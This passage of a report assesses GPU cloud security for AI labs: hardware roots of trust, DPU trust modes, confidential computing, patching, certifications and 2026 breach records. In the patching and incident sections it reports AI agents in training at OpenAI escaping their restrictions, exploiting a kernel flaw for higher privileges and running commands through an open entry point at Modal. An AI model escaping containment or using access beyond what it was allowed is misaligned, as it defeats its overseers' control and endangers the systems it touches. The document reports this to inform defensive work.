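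The main card, the Nitro Controller, starts before the rest of the server and checks its own code stage by stage. If any of that code has changed, the card can't decrypt the data it needs to continue, and AWS takes the server out of service. Otherwise, the Controller checks the firmware of the main board, the baseboard management controller (BMC) and the other parts. Meanwhile, the Nitro Security Chip holds the main processors and the BMC in reset, so altered firmware never runs.

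The Security Chip keeps working after startup, intercepting attempts to write to the main board's flash chips. It also sits between the BMC and the main processors, so AWS can block the link that tenants elsewhere have used to attack BMCs.

The Nitro Hypervisor has no network software, no general-purpose file system and no way to log in, which leaves an attacker little to exploit. AWS omits it on bare-metal servers, where the Nitro Controller starts and stops the machine through a private connection to the BMC, as AWS's *Passive communications design* explains.

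AWS states that no person or system can log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory. Employees who maintain a server have to use a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWSInsider (2024) reports that AWS calls Nitro the cornerstone of its protection for model weights. At one provider in the SemiAnalysis audit, by contrast, a single key opened a whole cluster.

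### Google's Titan and Titanium

Google puts a security chip called Titan on its servers, network equipment and other devices, according to Google's *Titan hardware chip* (2025). The chip sits between the flash memory that holds the firmware and the components that boot from it, such as the BMC and the main processor, and checks the firmware. A machine whose firmware fails the check can't join Google's production systems. Titan also lets Google revoke old firmware, so an attacker can't reinstall a genuine but vulnerable version.

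Titan is part of a larger design called Titanium (Google 2024). Separate offload processors encrypt data on its way to storage and across the network. Google never stores a drive's keys permanently on the machine that contains the drive, and its key service can withhold them from a machine with unexpected firmware. Google also designs its own motherboards without the debugging ports that an intruder in the data center could plug into.

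Google explicitly plans for the kind of tampering that Cloudborne demonstrated. Its Titan chip rejects unauthorized firmware. Google also power-cycles the whole machine between bare-metal customers and confirms that the firmware measurements match the expected ones.

Some of Google's bare-metal servers, such as the X4 type, use another manufacturer's design. Google routes their management traffic through its own offload processors, so it doesn't rely on the manufacturer's login system or encryption. A neocloud with standard servers could do something similar by putting every BMC behind a gateway, as CoreWeave does for its largest customers.

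Google says that the offload processors keep its own administrators out of customers' environments and that sensitive administrative actions require more than one person. A stolen employee account should therefore not be enough to reach a customer's VM.

### Microsoft's Azure Boost and Cerberus

Azure Boost moves Azure's management software and its network and storage work from the main processor to a separate controller. Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* adds that a server can access Azure only after its security configuration passes a check.

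Microsoft's root-of-trust chip, Cerberus, measures the firmware of the host, the BMC and attached devices such as network cards, and compares it with a list of authorized versions. A separate service then uses the results to determine whether the server may join Microsoft's fleet. A server that fails, perhaps because somebody tampered with it in the data center, loses all communication until engineers have investigated the cause.

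Newer Azure servers also contain a chip, the Integrated HSM, that holds encryption keys even while a program is using them, so an attacker who reads the server's memory doesn't find the keys there.

Microsoft intends Cerberus to catch insiders who alter firmware, including people with administrator rights or physical access. It doesn't by itself stop an administrator from reading a customer's data. To prevent that, Microsoft offers confidential computing, which encrypts a VM's memory so that even the hypervisor can't read it.

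### What outsiders have verified

Most of these descriptions come from the companies themselves. AWS has the strongest outside evidence. In late 2022 it hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review Nitro's design, and *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) announced the result. AWS reports that NCC found no gaps "as a matter of design" in AWS's claims, including that employees cannot log in to a host and that no administrative command can reach customer content there. A design review doesn't show that every server follows the design, and AWS paid for this one. But AWS has put its limits on operator access into its service terms, so a customer could hold the company to them.

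In 2026 AWS released the Nitro Isolation Engine, the part of its hypervisor that controls access to VMs' memory. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* reports a mathematical proof that no unauthorized party can read or change a VM's private data. The proof covers every possible state of a mathematical model of the engine, whereas ordinary testing checks only selected cases.

The proof covers only the commands that create, run and remove a VM, though AWS plans to extend it to other major components. It holds only if the hardware and the compiler, which translates the source code for the processor, work correctly. The engine first became available on servers with Graviton5, AWS's own general-purpose processor, so it doesn't yet help a lab on the usual GPU servers. AWS says it will let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs.

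Microsoft opened part of its hardware to outside review through OCP SAFE. It founded the program in 2023 with Google and the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Approved security firms examine a manufacturer's firmware and issue signed endorsements. Microsoft has published the Integrated HSM's firmware and the review report, so a skilled customer can check the work. Google has published an outside review of the encryption in one of its confidential storage products and uses open-source designs in its chips. These reviews cover individual components, so they provide less evidence about a whole server than NCC's review does.

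### What a neocloud buys instead

A typical neocloud buys GPU servers from manufacturers such as Supermicro and Dell and adds Nvidia's BlueField data processing units (DPUs). According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia's reference architecture practically requires the BlueField-3 for the frontend network.

A BlueField has its own BMC. When the server starts, the card blocks the server's network access until software on the card has loaded its rules. The card checks the first packet of each new connection. If the rules allow the connection, the card's hardware switch can pass the remaining packets without involving the card's processor cores, which keeps the network fast.

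CoreWeave uses the BlueField-3 cards in its Kubernetes servers much as AWS uses Nitro Cards, including for network booting, and it runs software that checks the cards' firmware and configuration. However, CoreWeave limits the cards' protections to "supported" servers, so a lab should confirm that its servers are supported. CoreWeave's *Building for What's Next* (2025) says that the company's servers also attest to their firmware at startup using SPDM, a standard that lets components prove which firmware they contain.

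The DPU covers only part of what Nitro covers. It controls the network path but not the flash chips on the main board, which remain the server manufacturer's responsibility. A neocloud's security therefore depends on how carefully it combines features from several companies. It also depends on choosing the right DPU setting.

### Two trust settings on the same card

Nvidia's *Modes of Operation* lists two ways to run the card as a DPU. In the default "host-trusted" mode, the server's administrator can also manage the card. In "zero-trust" mode, only someone working through the card's own system or its BMC can.

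Nvidia's default makes sense in a company's own data center, where the same people usually own the server and the card. In a bare-metal cloud, the tenant is the administrator, so the default trusts the party that the provider wants to isolate, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

| What a tenant with root on the server can do | Default setting | Zero-trust mode, fully restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the card's Linux system through a private link called RShim | Yes | No |
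| Install different firmware on the card | Yes | No |
| Take ownership of a network port | Yes | No |
| Read the card's hardware counters and trace its activity | Yes | No |
| Switch the card to plain network-card mode | Yes | No |

Switching a BlueField-3 DPU to plain network-card mode deactivates its processor cores, so any firewall or tenant rules running on them stop working. By default, a tenant can request this change from the server, and it takes effect after a reset. If the network's switches also isolate tenants, the server may just lose its connection, but if the provider relied on the DPU alone, the tenant may have removed the barrier between tenants.

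Providers can turn on the zero-trust restrictions one at a time, so a provider that says it uses zero-trust mode may have applied only some of them. For example, it might disable RShim but still let the server flash new firmware. Nvidia's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT)* describes the complete arrangement, in which the provider manages the card through its BMC on a separate network and the server sees only an ordinary network card. This requires more equipment and setup than managing the card from the server, which may be why some providers leave the default in place.

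### The misconfigured server

The misconfigured DPU that the SemiAnalysis testers found had an open RShim link, visible from inside the rented server. Nanos and colleagues don't name the provider. They also don't report changing anything on the card, so the finding shows an exposed link but not a compromise of the card.

A tenant who used that link could reach the software that enforces the provider's network rules. Nanos and colleagues also mention CVE-2025-23299, a flaw in a management interface of BlueField and ConnectX cards that could let a highly privileged local user run code. They believe RShim access offers a direct way to exploit it, but Nvidia's public advisory doesn't name RShim as the affected part. A tenant could alter the card without exploiting any bug, because Nvidia's documented procedure for the default setting lets the server install a complete new system on the card.

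Such a change survives reinstalling the server because the card has its own storage, so the next tenant's traffic would pass through the altered card. If the card also handles network booting, it might be able to interfere with the reinstallation, unless the server verifies the signature of what it downloads.

A provider that finds a card in the wrong setting should reflash it through its BMC before switching it to zero-trust mode. Switching modes alone would shut out the current tenant but leave any altered software running on the card, and might make the tampering harder to see from the server. The same applies to the card in every server that has already hosted a tenant in the default setting.

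### The backend network and BlueField Astra

Even when a DPU is properly locked, other cards usually handle the backend network. On a bare-metal server, the tenant's operating system normally configures these cards, which is one reason a missing InfiniBand management key matters so much.

In January 2026 Nvidia announced BlueField Astra, which extends the DPU's control to the backend network. In Vera Rubin NVL72 servers, a BlueField-4 DPU connects directly to the backend network cards and sets their rules, and the tenant can use those cards but not configure them. Nvidia says this is the first time the DPU controls all network traffic into and out of a server.

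This brings a standard server closer to Nitro, and any neocloud that buys the system can use it. But Astra depends on the wiring inside the new machines, so a software update won't add it to the many older GPU servers already in use. Providers also have to configure it correctly.

### Caliptra and Nebius's own servers

Open designs could narrow the gap in firmware checking. One is Caliptra, a root of trust that chip designers build directly into a processor or GPU. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia developed it together, and Microsoft says version 2.0, released in April 2025, added protection against attacks by future quantum computers.

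A separate security chip reads the firmware over a slow connection on the circuit board, and Google notes that an attacker with physical access can tamper with that connection. Caliptra avoids this weakness because it is a root of trust built into the chip itself. It measures the code inside the same package that runs it and signs the result.

A neocloud can get this protection by buying processors that contain Caliptra, without designing anything itself. But a measurement is only useful if somebody compares it with the right value and excludes machines that fail. Google and Microsoft have built fleet-wide systems for this. A neocloud needs an equivalent system, with approved values from every manufacturer whose parts it uses, and must update those values with each firmware release.

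Nebius, by contrast, designs many of its own servers, and these made up a significant part of its fleet in 2025, according to its *2025 Sustainability Report*. Its head of hardware told Nvidia's developer conference in March 2025 that Nebius wanted firmware it could easily change on any component, partly to fix security problems quickly, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nebius' GTC session highlights best practices for building an AI cloud platform* (2025). Nebius also tests new servers at the factory with the latest firmware.

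This should shorten the wait for a patch, at least for the parts Nebius controls. The company still depends on Nvidia for the GPUs and their firmware, and it publicly promotes its own servers mostly for using about 20% less electricity for the same computing. Firmware that is easy to change also helps attackers unless the hardware accepts only properly signed versions. Nebius reduces this danger by giving its ordinary customers VMs.

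### GPU confidential computing

GPU confidential computing protects the tenant from the provider, whereas the measures described so far mostly protect the provider's systems from the tenant. Nvidia introduced it with the H100, and it works with a feature of recent AMD and Intel processors that encrypts a VM's memory. The GPU accepts work only from that VM, encrypts data passing between them, and blocks other software from reading the GPU's memory. An administrator who controls the hypervisor then sees only encrypted data.

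Attestation lets a lab check these protections before it releases its weights. The lab stores the weights encrypted and keeps the key outside the cluster. Before a job starts, the processor and GPU produce signed evidence of their identity, firmware and settings. A verification service checks this evidence, and a separate key store releases the key to the VM only if the evidence passes. Russinovich (2026), Microsoft's Azure technology chief, describes this sequence for Azure. If the provider had turned the protection off or installed unknown firmware, the lab would withhold the key, and the weights on a stolen drive or copied VM would be unreadable.

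The protection doesn't stop attackers inside the VM. An AI agent with root access there can read the weights, and so can a thief with a lab employee's login. The provider can still see when jobs run and how much power they use, and it can switch the machine off.

Physical access is a more serious limit. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack. They placed a device costing under $1,000 between a server's memory and its processor, recorded the encrypted traffic and recovered secret keys, including keys used for attestation. An attacker with those keys could make an unprotected machine look protected, and the researchers showed that this also undermines Nvidia's GPU attestation. AMD and Intel consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their security features.

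The attack requires someone to open the server, so confidential computing remains a strong extra barrier against other tenants and remote intruders. It is much weaker against a technician whom a state has bribed or planted, which is one of the cases where a lab would most want to rely on it. Cameras, locked racks and supervised repairs therefore still matter, and Patrick Wendell's complaint that some neoclouds don't understand physical security becomes more worrying.

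The slowdown from confidential computing depends mainly on how much data moves between the processor and the GPU. In 2024, engineers at Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, measured a performance loss of less than 7% for most language-model requests on a single H100, and almost none for large models. Training across thousands of GPUs moves far more data between machines, and encrypting the backend network may reduce performance more, so the result is a better guide to serving a model than to training one.

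The availability of confidential computing for GPUs is uneven. Azure has rented out confidential VMs with one H100 since 2024, but a training run needs many whole servers. Newer Nvidia GPUs can also protect the links between GPUs, which makes larger confidential systems practical. Among neoclouds, Nebius lists "confidential computing controls" in its security program, but a customer would need to find out which GPUs and server sizes they cover. CoreWeave's bare-metal servers have no provider-run VM to protect. A tenant could create its own confidential VM if CoreWeave has enabled the feature in the motherboard's settings, but the tenant would have to operate it.

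"Confidential computing" also has two meanings. AWS uses it for Nitro's design as a whole, because AWS operators can't reach customers' machines. Customers get that protection without changing anything, but they have to trust hardware that AWS designed and runs. With GPU confidential computing, customers rely on Nvidia and either AMD or Intel, and can check those companies' signatures directly. A lab comparing offers should find out which one a provider means.

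### One owner or many suppliers

Custom hardware lets a hyperscaler control its own patching. AWS can update its Nitro Cards and hypervisor while customers' programs keep running, and Google can revoke a bad firmware version across its fleet. A neocloud may have to wait for fixes from Nvidia, the server manufacturer and the manufacturer's firmware supplier, then test them together and usually restart the servers. Supermicro's customers, for example, could have done little to shorten the long wait for its final BMC patches.

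Outsiders can examine commodity hardware more easily than a hyperscaler's private designs. Anybody can buy a Supermicro board or a BlueField card and take it apart, and outside firms have found many flaws that way, but few people outside AWS can do the same with a Nitro Card. Commodity hardware therefore has more known flaws partly because more people have looked for them, and a serious mistake in a private design could go unnoticed for longer.

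But because so many neoclouds follow Nvidia's blueprint and use the same cards, an attacker who learns to exploit a BlueField can try the method on almost all of them. Fixes reach providers at different times, leaving the slowest exposed after the rest have patched. A flaw in Nitro would also affect a huge number of customers, but AWS could fix all the affected servers itself.

Hyperscalers share some of this risk because they buy the same GPUs as neoclouds. Their own chips can limit what a compromised GPU does to the rest of the server, but they can't repair a flaw in the GPU itself.

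On the evidence available, the hyperscalers' hardware is clearly better at stopping a bare-metal tenant from tampering with the machine, and AWS has the best-documented limits on its own staff. A neocloud with locked DPUs, firmware attestation and isolated BMCs can achieve much of the same protection, but it has to get each setting right on every server, while AWS builds these controls into the server's design. Tenants can check one of the most important settings, because a BlueField in zero-trust mode reports its operating mode to the server as read-only. A lab with root can run that check on every machine it receives and again whenever a server comes back from repair.

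## Security staff, patching and certification

Locking a DPU, reflashing a BMC or setting an InfiniBand key takes a trained person, or software that a trained person wrote and maintains. CoreWeave had 2,189 employees at the end of 2025 and, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*), ran 43 data centers, up from 10 two years earlier. That is about 50 employees per data center, including salespeople, software developers and accountants as well as technicians.

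CoreWeave does not publish the size of its security team. US rules require a listed company to describe how its board oversees cybersecurity risk, but not how many people work on security. CoreWeave says only that its security team has experience from cloud operators, national laboratories and other critical systems.

Part of that team is very new. CoreWeave announced in October 2025 that it would seek permission to sell to US government agencies. Its job advertisement for a *Federal Compliance, Security Technical Program Manager* describes the hire as a "founding member" of the group that will align its cloud with federal security rules. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have had such teams for many years.

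Nebius describes its structure in more detail. One executive is responsible for security and reports to the chief executive, and a committee of senior security managers coordinates the work. First responders are on call and can pass incidents to specialists. In 2025 Nebius reviewed its security rules and wrote them up as more than 50 policies. That was sensible for a company about a year old, though written policies don't show whether engineers follow them.

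Microsoft reported in 2024 that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on its Secure Future Initiative, a program it started after Chinese hackers read US officials' email. That is more than 15 times CoreWeave's entire workforce. But the figure covers work on all of Microsoft's products, including Windows and Office, so it doesn't show how many people protect Azure's GPU servers.

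Headcount matters most when a security team is small. A week has 168 hours, so a company needs at least four or five people to keep one specialist on duty at all times. Covering four specialties around the clock, such as InfiniBand, firmware, the Linux kernel and intrusion detection, takes about 20 people. A neocloud with three security engineers can't do this, however good they are, so when something goes wrong at night it has to wake somebody up or wait until morning.

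Above that minimum, the number of security staff is a much weaker guide to how secure a provider is. Azure failed SemiAnalysis's check on Nvidia's driver despite Microsoft's very large security effort. The design of a provider's systems also affects how many security staff it needs. AWS has removed the means for its staff to log in to a Nitro server, so it doesn't have to monitor those logins, whereas a provider with one key that opens every server has to monitor that key constantly.

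### From private notice to a patched fleet

A researcher who finds a flaw in a GPU driver usually tells the manufacturer first and gives it time to prepare a fix. Ninety days is standard, though Nanos and colleagues report that AMD recently imposed 124. During this embargo, those who know about the flaw agree to keep it secret.

Through its early-notice program, Nvidia tells some cloud providers about flaws before they are published, so the providers can prepare and test a fix and start installing it on the day of publication. Nanos and colleagues recommend that every neocloud join. CoreWeave lists "robust embargo programs" among its strengths.

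A processor flaw from November 2023 shows the benefit. Intel rated its severity 8.8 out of 10, and CoreWeave's *Information Security Advisories* state that the company had upgraded its systems before Intel made the flaw public. Customers didn't need to do anything. CoreWeave doesn't explain how it did this, but Intel most likely gave it advance notice.

A provider without early notice of a vulnerability starts work on publication day, at the same time as the attackers. It has to find which servers run the affected version, build a new system image and test it on a few machines. Then it can update the idle servers, followed by the busy ones, which take longest. The provider remains exposed until the last server has restarted on the new version.

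Only a few of the neoclouds in the 2026 audit had an automated system for following security bulletins, according to Nanos and colleagues. Most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. On a monthly cycle, a flaw disclosed on a random day goes unpatched for 15 days on average and up to a month, whereas the audit team built a working takeover of another tenant in an afternoon.

Early notice of security flaws may be losing some of its value. Several researchers using the same AI model can now find the same bug in the same week, and some of them may be attackers. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, has said that handling such bugs on a private list wastes everybody's time. His argument is strongest for open-source software such as the Linux kernel, whose code anyone can search. Nvidia's firmware is harder for outsiders to search, so a provider still gains from early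 notice of its flaws.

### One flaw at six operators

On April 29, 2026, researchers published Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that lets an ordinary user become root. A working attack was public from the start. The *Security advisory* (2026) from Hyperstack, a smaller GPU cloud, rates the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10. Copy Fail affected nearly every Linux server in use, so cloud providers' responses to it are easy to compare.

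Hyperstack published its advisory the next day, with a workaround for customers to apply to each of their VMs. The workaround needed no restart.

Nebius put the fix into its standard images and the Slurm clusters it manages. Customers with VMs already running had to recreate them from the new image. For those who couldn't, Nebius' security advisory *CVE-2026-31431* describes how to switch off the vulnerable part of the kernel instead. A customer who missed the advisory and left an old VM running remained exposed.

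On Pennsylvania State University's shared research cluster, the vulnerable part was built into the kernel, so administrators could not switch it off as easily. Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-04-30* (2026) reports that they discovered the problem on the morning of April 30 and rebooted the cluster rather than remain exposed, which killed every running job.

AWS took longer than its size might suggest. *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (AWS, 2026), dated May 13, lists fixes as already out for Amazon's own version of Linux but due between May 15 and 20 for several managed services. Training jobs that customers launched after May 15 would get the new kernel automatically. On HyperPod, Amazon's service for long training runs on large clusters, customers would have to install the patch themselves once AWS made it available, which is similar to what Nebius asked of its customers.

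Arges, Zaman and Islam report in *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability* that the company's existing detection tools could recognize the attack within minutes and that no service was disrupted. A provider that can detect an attack has more time to patch without rushing.

Instaclustr, which hosts databases, was the slowest of the six. Its *Security Advisory* (2026) describes workarounds on all its managed machines in June, more than a month after Copy Fail became public, and complete fixes in the regular July maintenance. By then two related kernel flaws, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, had appeared. A fixed maintenance cycle handles clusters of flaws badly, because each new flaw starts another wait for a patch.

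CoreWeave is harder to assess because its public advisory list had only three entries in July 2026, the newest of them two years old. According to that entry, CoreWeave had upgraded its own platform by July 2, 2024, within a day of the security firm Qualys publishing a serious flaw in OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins. The list had nothing on Copy Fail, though CoreWeave may have told its customers about it directly. Nebius and AWS both publicly described how they dealt with it.

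Kernel flaws of this kind matter to a lab even when it shares no servers. In July 2026, AI agents in training at OpenAI escaped their restrictions and used a recent public kernel flaw to gain higher privileges on the company's research systems. Nanos and colleagues guess that it was Fragnesia, which had been public since May. On a bare-metal cluster the lab installs kernel patches itself, so its servers can stay vulnerable even if the provider responds quickly.

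### What it costs to patch a running cluster

Training jobs make patching unusually disruptive. All the GPUs in a large run work in step, so stopping one server normally stops the rest. A new kernel generally needs a restart, and OSG warned in May that Nvidia's driver updates may need one too. With each restart, the job also loses whatever it has computed since its last checkpoint.

At $3 per GPU-hour, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs costs $48,000 an hour, so a lab pays $96,000 for idle machines during a two-hour update. Monthly updates of that length are affordable, since they add up to 24 hours a year, or about 0.3% of the annual rent. Labs are reluctant to stop for them because they are working to a deadline and a new driver might slow the job or break it.

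The provider can patch with fewer interruptions by keeping spare servers on the new version and swapping them in when a hardware failure stops the job anyway. A provider that restarts repaired machines from a central image, as CoreWeave does, can also patch them during the repair. Neither method reaches every server quickly, so an urgent flaw may still require stopping the whole job.

Smaller providers sometimes let customers decide whether to patch. Massed Compute's *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Vulnerability* (2024) says that the company had updated its VMs and some of its bare-metal servers for new rentals. Existing customers who wanted the patch had to contact the company, because it required rebooting their machines. This lets customers choose when to reboot, but a customer who never reads the notice keeps the old driver for as long as the rental lasts.

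Only the provider can update the DPUs, BMCs and network switches, and it needs the lab's agreement to interrupt a run. The contract can set a regular maintenance window, and a shorter notice period for flaws that attackers are already using.

### Paying strangers to find flaws

Bug bounties give outsiders a reason to report a flaw to the company instead of selling it. Azure and Google Cloud pay six-figure bounties and hold live hacking contests with prize pools above $100,000. AWS and Oracle pay nothing for reports, according to Nanos and colleagues. The server makers Dell and Supermicro accept reports but don't pay for them either.

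Together AI is the only neocloud known to pay for vulnerability reports, which it does through HackerOne. Nanos and colleagues say the others at best publish a contact address in a standard file on their websites.

The lack of a bug bounty is weak evidence of poor security, since AWS pays none and has the best-documented isolation of any provider. Clear rules for security researchers may matter more. The four hyperscalers state which systems researchers may test and promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules. Without such a promise, a customer who notices another tenant's server on the network has a good reason not to report it.

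Bounties also work only if researchers trust the company. AMD recently changed its rules after the fact and refused to pay a researcher a $10,000 bounty for a flaw that let an attacker run code on AMD systems. Other researchers who heard about it may hesitate to report flaws they find.

### What the certificates test

A security certificate shows customers that an outside auditor examined something. How useful it is depends on what the auditor examined, which the provider usually decides.

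SOC 2 is a report by an accounting firm under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The provider describes a system and lists its own controls, such as "we remove a departing employee's access within one day". The auditor judges these controls against general criteria. The security criteria are compulsory, and the provider can add others, such as availability and confidentiality. For a Type I report, the auditor assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests samples to see whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

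One company can hold several SOC 2 reports that differ in scope and type, and a "SOC 2" badge would not show these differences. CrowdStrike, a security firm, has Type II reports for its corporate operations and its main product but only a Type I report for its forensic laboratory.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company seeking certification defines which part of its business the certificate covers, assesses the risks there, and chooses controls from a standard catalog, justifying any it leaves out. An accredited auditor then checks that the company runs this process properly, and returns every year. ISO 27017 adds guidance for cloud services, and ISO 27018 covers personal data in public clouds.

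FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, goes deeper than either. The government sets the controls, based on a long catalog from NIST, and an independent assessor tests them. The provider must then keep reporting on its flaws and fixes. FedRAMP is also introducing a faster process, 20x. In early November 2026, FedRAMP listed 557 certified services, 37 of them certified through 20x. The AI search company Perplexity had just received the first full Class C certificate. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) describes Class C as the closest match to the old "moderate" level.

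Even FedRAMP has approved a provider without the evidence its reviewers wanted. In 2024, federal reviewers criticized a major Microsoft cloud product for its "lack of proper detailed security documentation". For years, Microsoft had not fully explained how it protects sensitive data as it moves between servers. Dudley and Burke (2026) reported in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit.”*, for the news organization ProPublica, that FedRAMP approved the product anyway. A customer who saw only the approval would not have known that the reviewers' question about data protection was still open.

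None of these schemes has a requirement written for GPU clusters. Under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, a provider must restrict access and separate customers, but neither mentions InfiniBand keys, DPU modes or network card firmware. An auditor looks at these only if the provider has listed them as controls.

New buildings are another gap in audit coverage. CoreWeave went from 32 data centers to 43 during 2025, so about a quarter of its sites at year's end had been open for less than a year. A Type II report for 2025 could have tested those sites for only part of the year, if it included them at all. CoreWeave also rents space from data-center owners and requires them by contract to follow the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 frameworks. Auditors often leave such suppliers out of the provider's report, so a lab may have to ask for the building owner's report as well.

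### Who holds what

| Provider | SOC 2 Type II | ISO certificates | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Yes | 27001, 27017, 27018 | Announced in October 2025 that it would apply |
| Nebius | Yes, including HIPAA (US health-data rules) | 27001, with five further standards that it counts as certifications | No sign of an entry |
| AWS | Yes | 27001, 27017, 27018 and others | 83 agency authorizations for its government cloud |
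| Azure | Yes | 27001, 27017, 27018 and others | 87 for its commercial cloud |
| Google Cloud | Yes | 27001, 27017, 27018 and others | 27 |

The FedRAMP figures are from May 2026 and count the letters in which agencies allowed their staff to use the service. Oracle's government cloud had 18. Lambda and Crusoe don't seem to have been on the register then, and FedRAMP added no neocloud in the month to early November.

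CoreWeave displays the four badges in its *Trust Center* and releases the reports on request. Each badge applies to specific products. When CoreWeave described its SOC 2 Type II report, it named two products, bare metal and its Kubernetes service. A lab that also records its experiments in Weights & Biases would need to check whether a separate report covers it.

Nebius has fewer certifications than it lists. Its *2025 Sustainability Report* lists six ISO certifications, but Nebius says on its website that it obtained ISO 27001 and "incorporated principles" from several of the others, so the six may amount to two separate certificates. The report also lists NIS2 and DORA as certifications, but they are European laws that Nebius says it aligned its controls with. The last item, CSA STAR Level 1, is a self-assessment questionnaire. Nebius still has the two documents that most customers ask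 for, an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report, and publishes a summary of the SOC 2 report.

CoreWeave is moving into government work before it has finished building the team for it. In July 2026 it announced a partnership with the defense contractor Leidos to serve US intelligence agencies. CoreWeave supplies the AI platform, and Leidos leads on the secure architecture (CoreWeave, 2026). Working with an experienced partner is a reasonable way to start, but it means commercial customers can't infer much about CoreWeave's own security from the security of that service.

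Labs may also press hosts to get certified. OpenAI and Perplexity have their own services on the register. Since November, FedRAMP has shown which outside resources each service depends on and which of those lack a certificate. A lab that wants to sell to the government therefore has a reason to prefer certified hosts, at least for the machines that serve government users.

### How a certified network can fail to separate tenants

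Nanos and colleagues don't say whether the provider whose network exposed 532 names held any certificate. It could easily have had both a SOC 2 Type II report and ISO 27001 certification.

Suppose a provider's SOC 2 description includes the control "We place each customer's servers in a separate network partition." The provider sets up 300 clusters during the year, and the auditor asks for evidence on 25 of them. For each one, an engineer supplies the order ticket and a printout showing that the customer's partition, such as 0xA601, exists. All 25 match, and the auditor records that the control worked.

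Every one of those clusters could still be open to its neighbors. The engineers created the new partition as promised, but they left the servers as full members of the default partition, which covers the whole network. The printout shows the right partition, but nobody asked for evidence that the servers had no other way to reach each other. Under the rules, the auditor made no mistake, because the provider did exactly what it had written down.

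A better-worded control would require that no customer's server be a full member of any partition containing another customer. An auditor who tested that would have caught the fault in this example at once, because every cluster had it. If only some clusters had the fault, sampling could miss it. With 5% of clusters misconfigured, a random sample of 25 has about a 28% chance (0.95^25) of including none of them. With 2% misconfigured, the chance is about 60%.

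The missing management key (M_Key) in the audit's other InfiniBand case would have been even harder to catch. An auditor has no reason to ask about an M_Key if the provider's list of controls doesn't mention one, and a cluster that the provider handed over in a rush after the audit period ended wouldn't be in the sample anyway.

A penetration test, in which the provider pays specialists to break in, could find both faults if the testers start with root on a rented bare-metal server. This can take minutes, as it did for the SemiAnalysis team, which used a standard set of InfiniBand tools. Testers who attack only the website and the public addresses never reach the backend network. CoreWeave and Nebius both say they commission or carry out penetration tests, so a lab can ask each of them whether the testers started from inside a tenant's server.

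## Incident records and cybersecurity disclosures in securities filings

Certificates and penetration tests cover a provider's defenses at the time of the examination. Reports of break-ins show where defenses failed. Companies listed on a US stock exchange must also tell investors about their cybersecurity, and they risk a lawsuit if they mislead them.

### Incidents reported in 2026

The following incidents, at GPU clouds and companies close to them, became public in the second half of 2026.

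| Date | Company | Cause | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Modal, a cloud for running AI programs | A customer left an entry point open, and an OpenAI agent used it | The agent ran commands from there |
| August | CyrusOne, which rents out data-center buildings | Unconfirmed | Hackers claim to have taken customer records, contracts and building diagrams |
| October 4 to 20 | Nvidia Brev, a platform for getting GPU machines | Unauthorized activity on the platform | Login keys to customers' VMs possibly exposed |
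| Discovered October 6 | Fireworks AI, an inference provider | Attackers used the company's internal credentials | Loss of billing data and, for some customers, passwords, datasets and incomplete models |
| October 23 to 24 | Fireworks AI and an unnamed cloud provider | Attackers came in through the cloud provider | Loss of tens of thousands of files, some with customer data |
| Reported in November | Three inference providers | Unknown | Theft of users' prompts over several months |
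| Reported in November | Lightning AI, an AI development platform | Unknown | Unknown |

CoreWeave, its subsidiary Weights & Biases, Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe do not appear in the table. Their absence is weak evidence about their security, because a breach can become public without the host being named. In the second Fireworks breach, the attackers first broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. A day later they used that provider to reach the machines and run their own program there (Greig 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). A lab that rents from a neocloud faces the same risk of losing data because its host's defenses failed. Neither Greig nor Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) names the host, which could be a neocloud or a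 hyperscaler and may have a clean public record.

The first Fireworks breach is the closest of these cases to a theft of model weights. Claims Journal reports that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. The incomplete models were presumably ones customers were still training. Fireworks attributes this breach to a cybercriminal group and has not said who was behind the second.

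Much less is known about the breach at Lightning AI. Nanos and colleagues mention it in half a line and give neither a cause nor an effect, so it can't support any conclusion about how GPU clouds fail.

The unauthorized activity at Nvidia's Brev lasted 16 days and may have exposed SSH keys, which let their holder log in to a remote machine without a password. An intruder with such a key doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the VM or the hypervisor. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports that Nvidia replaced the keys on customers' machines and found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

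The Modal case was part of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions. The agent got in through a customer's open entry point, so this was not a breach of the provider. Modal told Claims Journal (2026) that the agent had not compromised its platform. For labs, the case shows that a tenant can create a security hole even when the provider's platform is not compromised.

The account of the CyrusOne breach relies on the attackers' claims. TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider* reports that the group demanded $13 million and claimed to have stolen 12.9 million customer-management records and 600 gigabytes of documents. If the building diagrams are genuine, they could help someone plan a physical break-in. CyrusOne's customers include Microsoft and Meta, so hyperscalers also depend on the security of their landlords.

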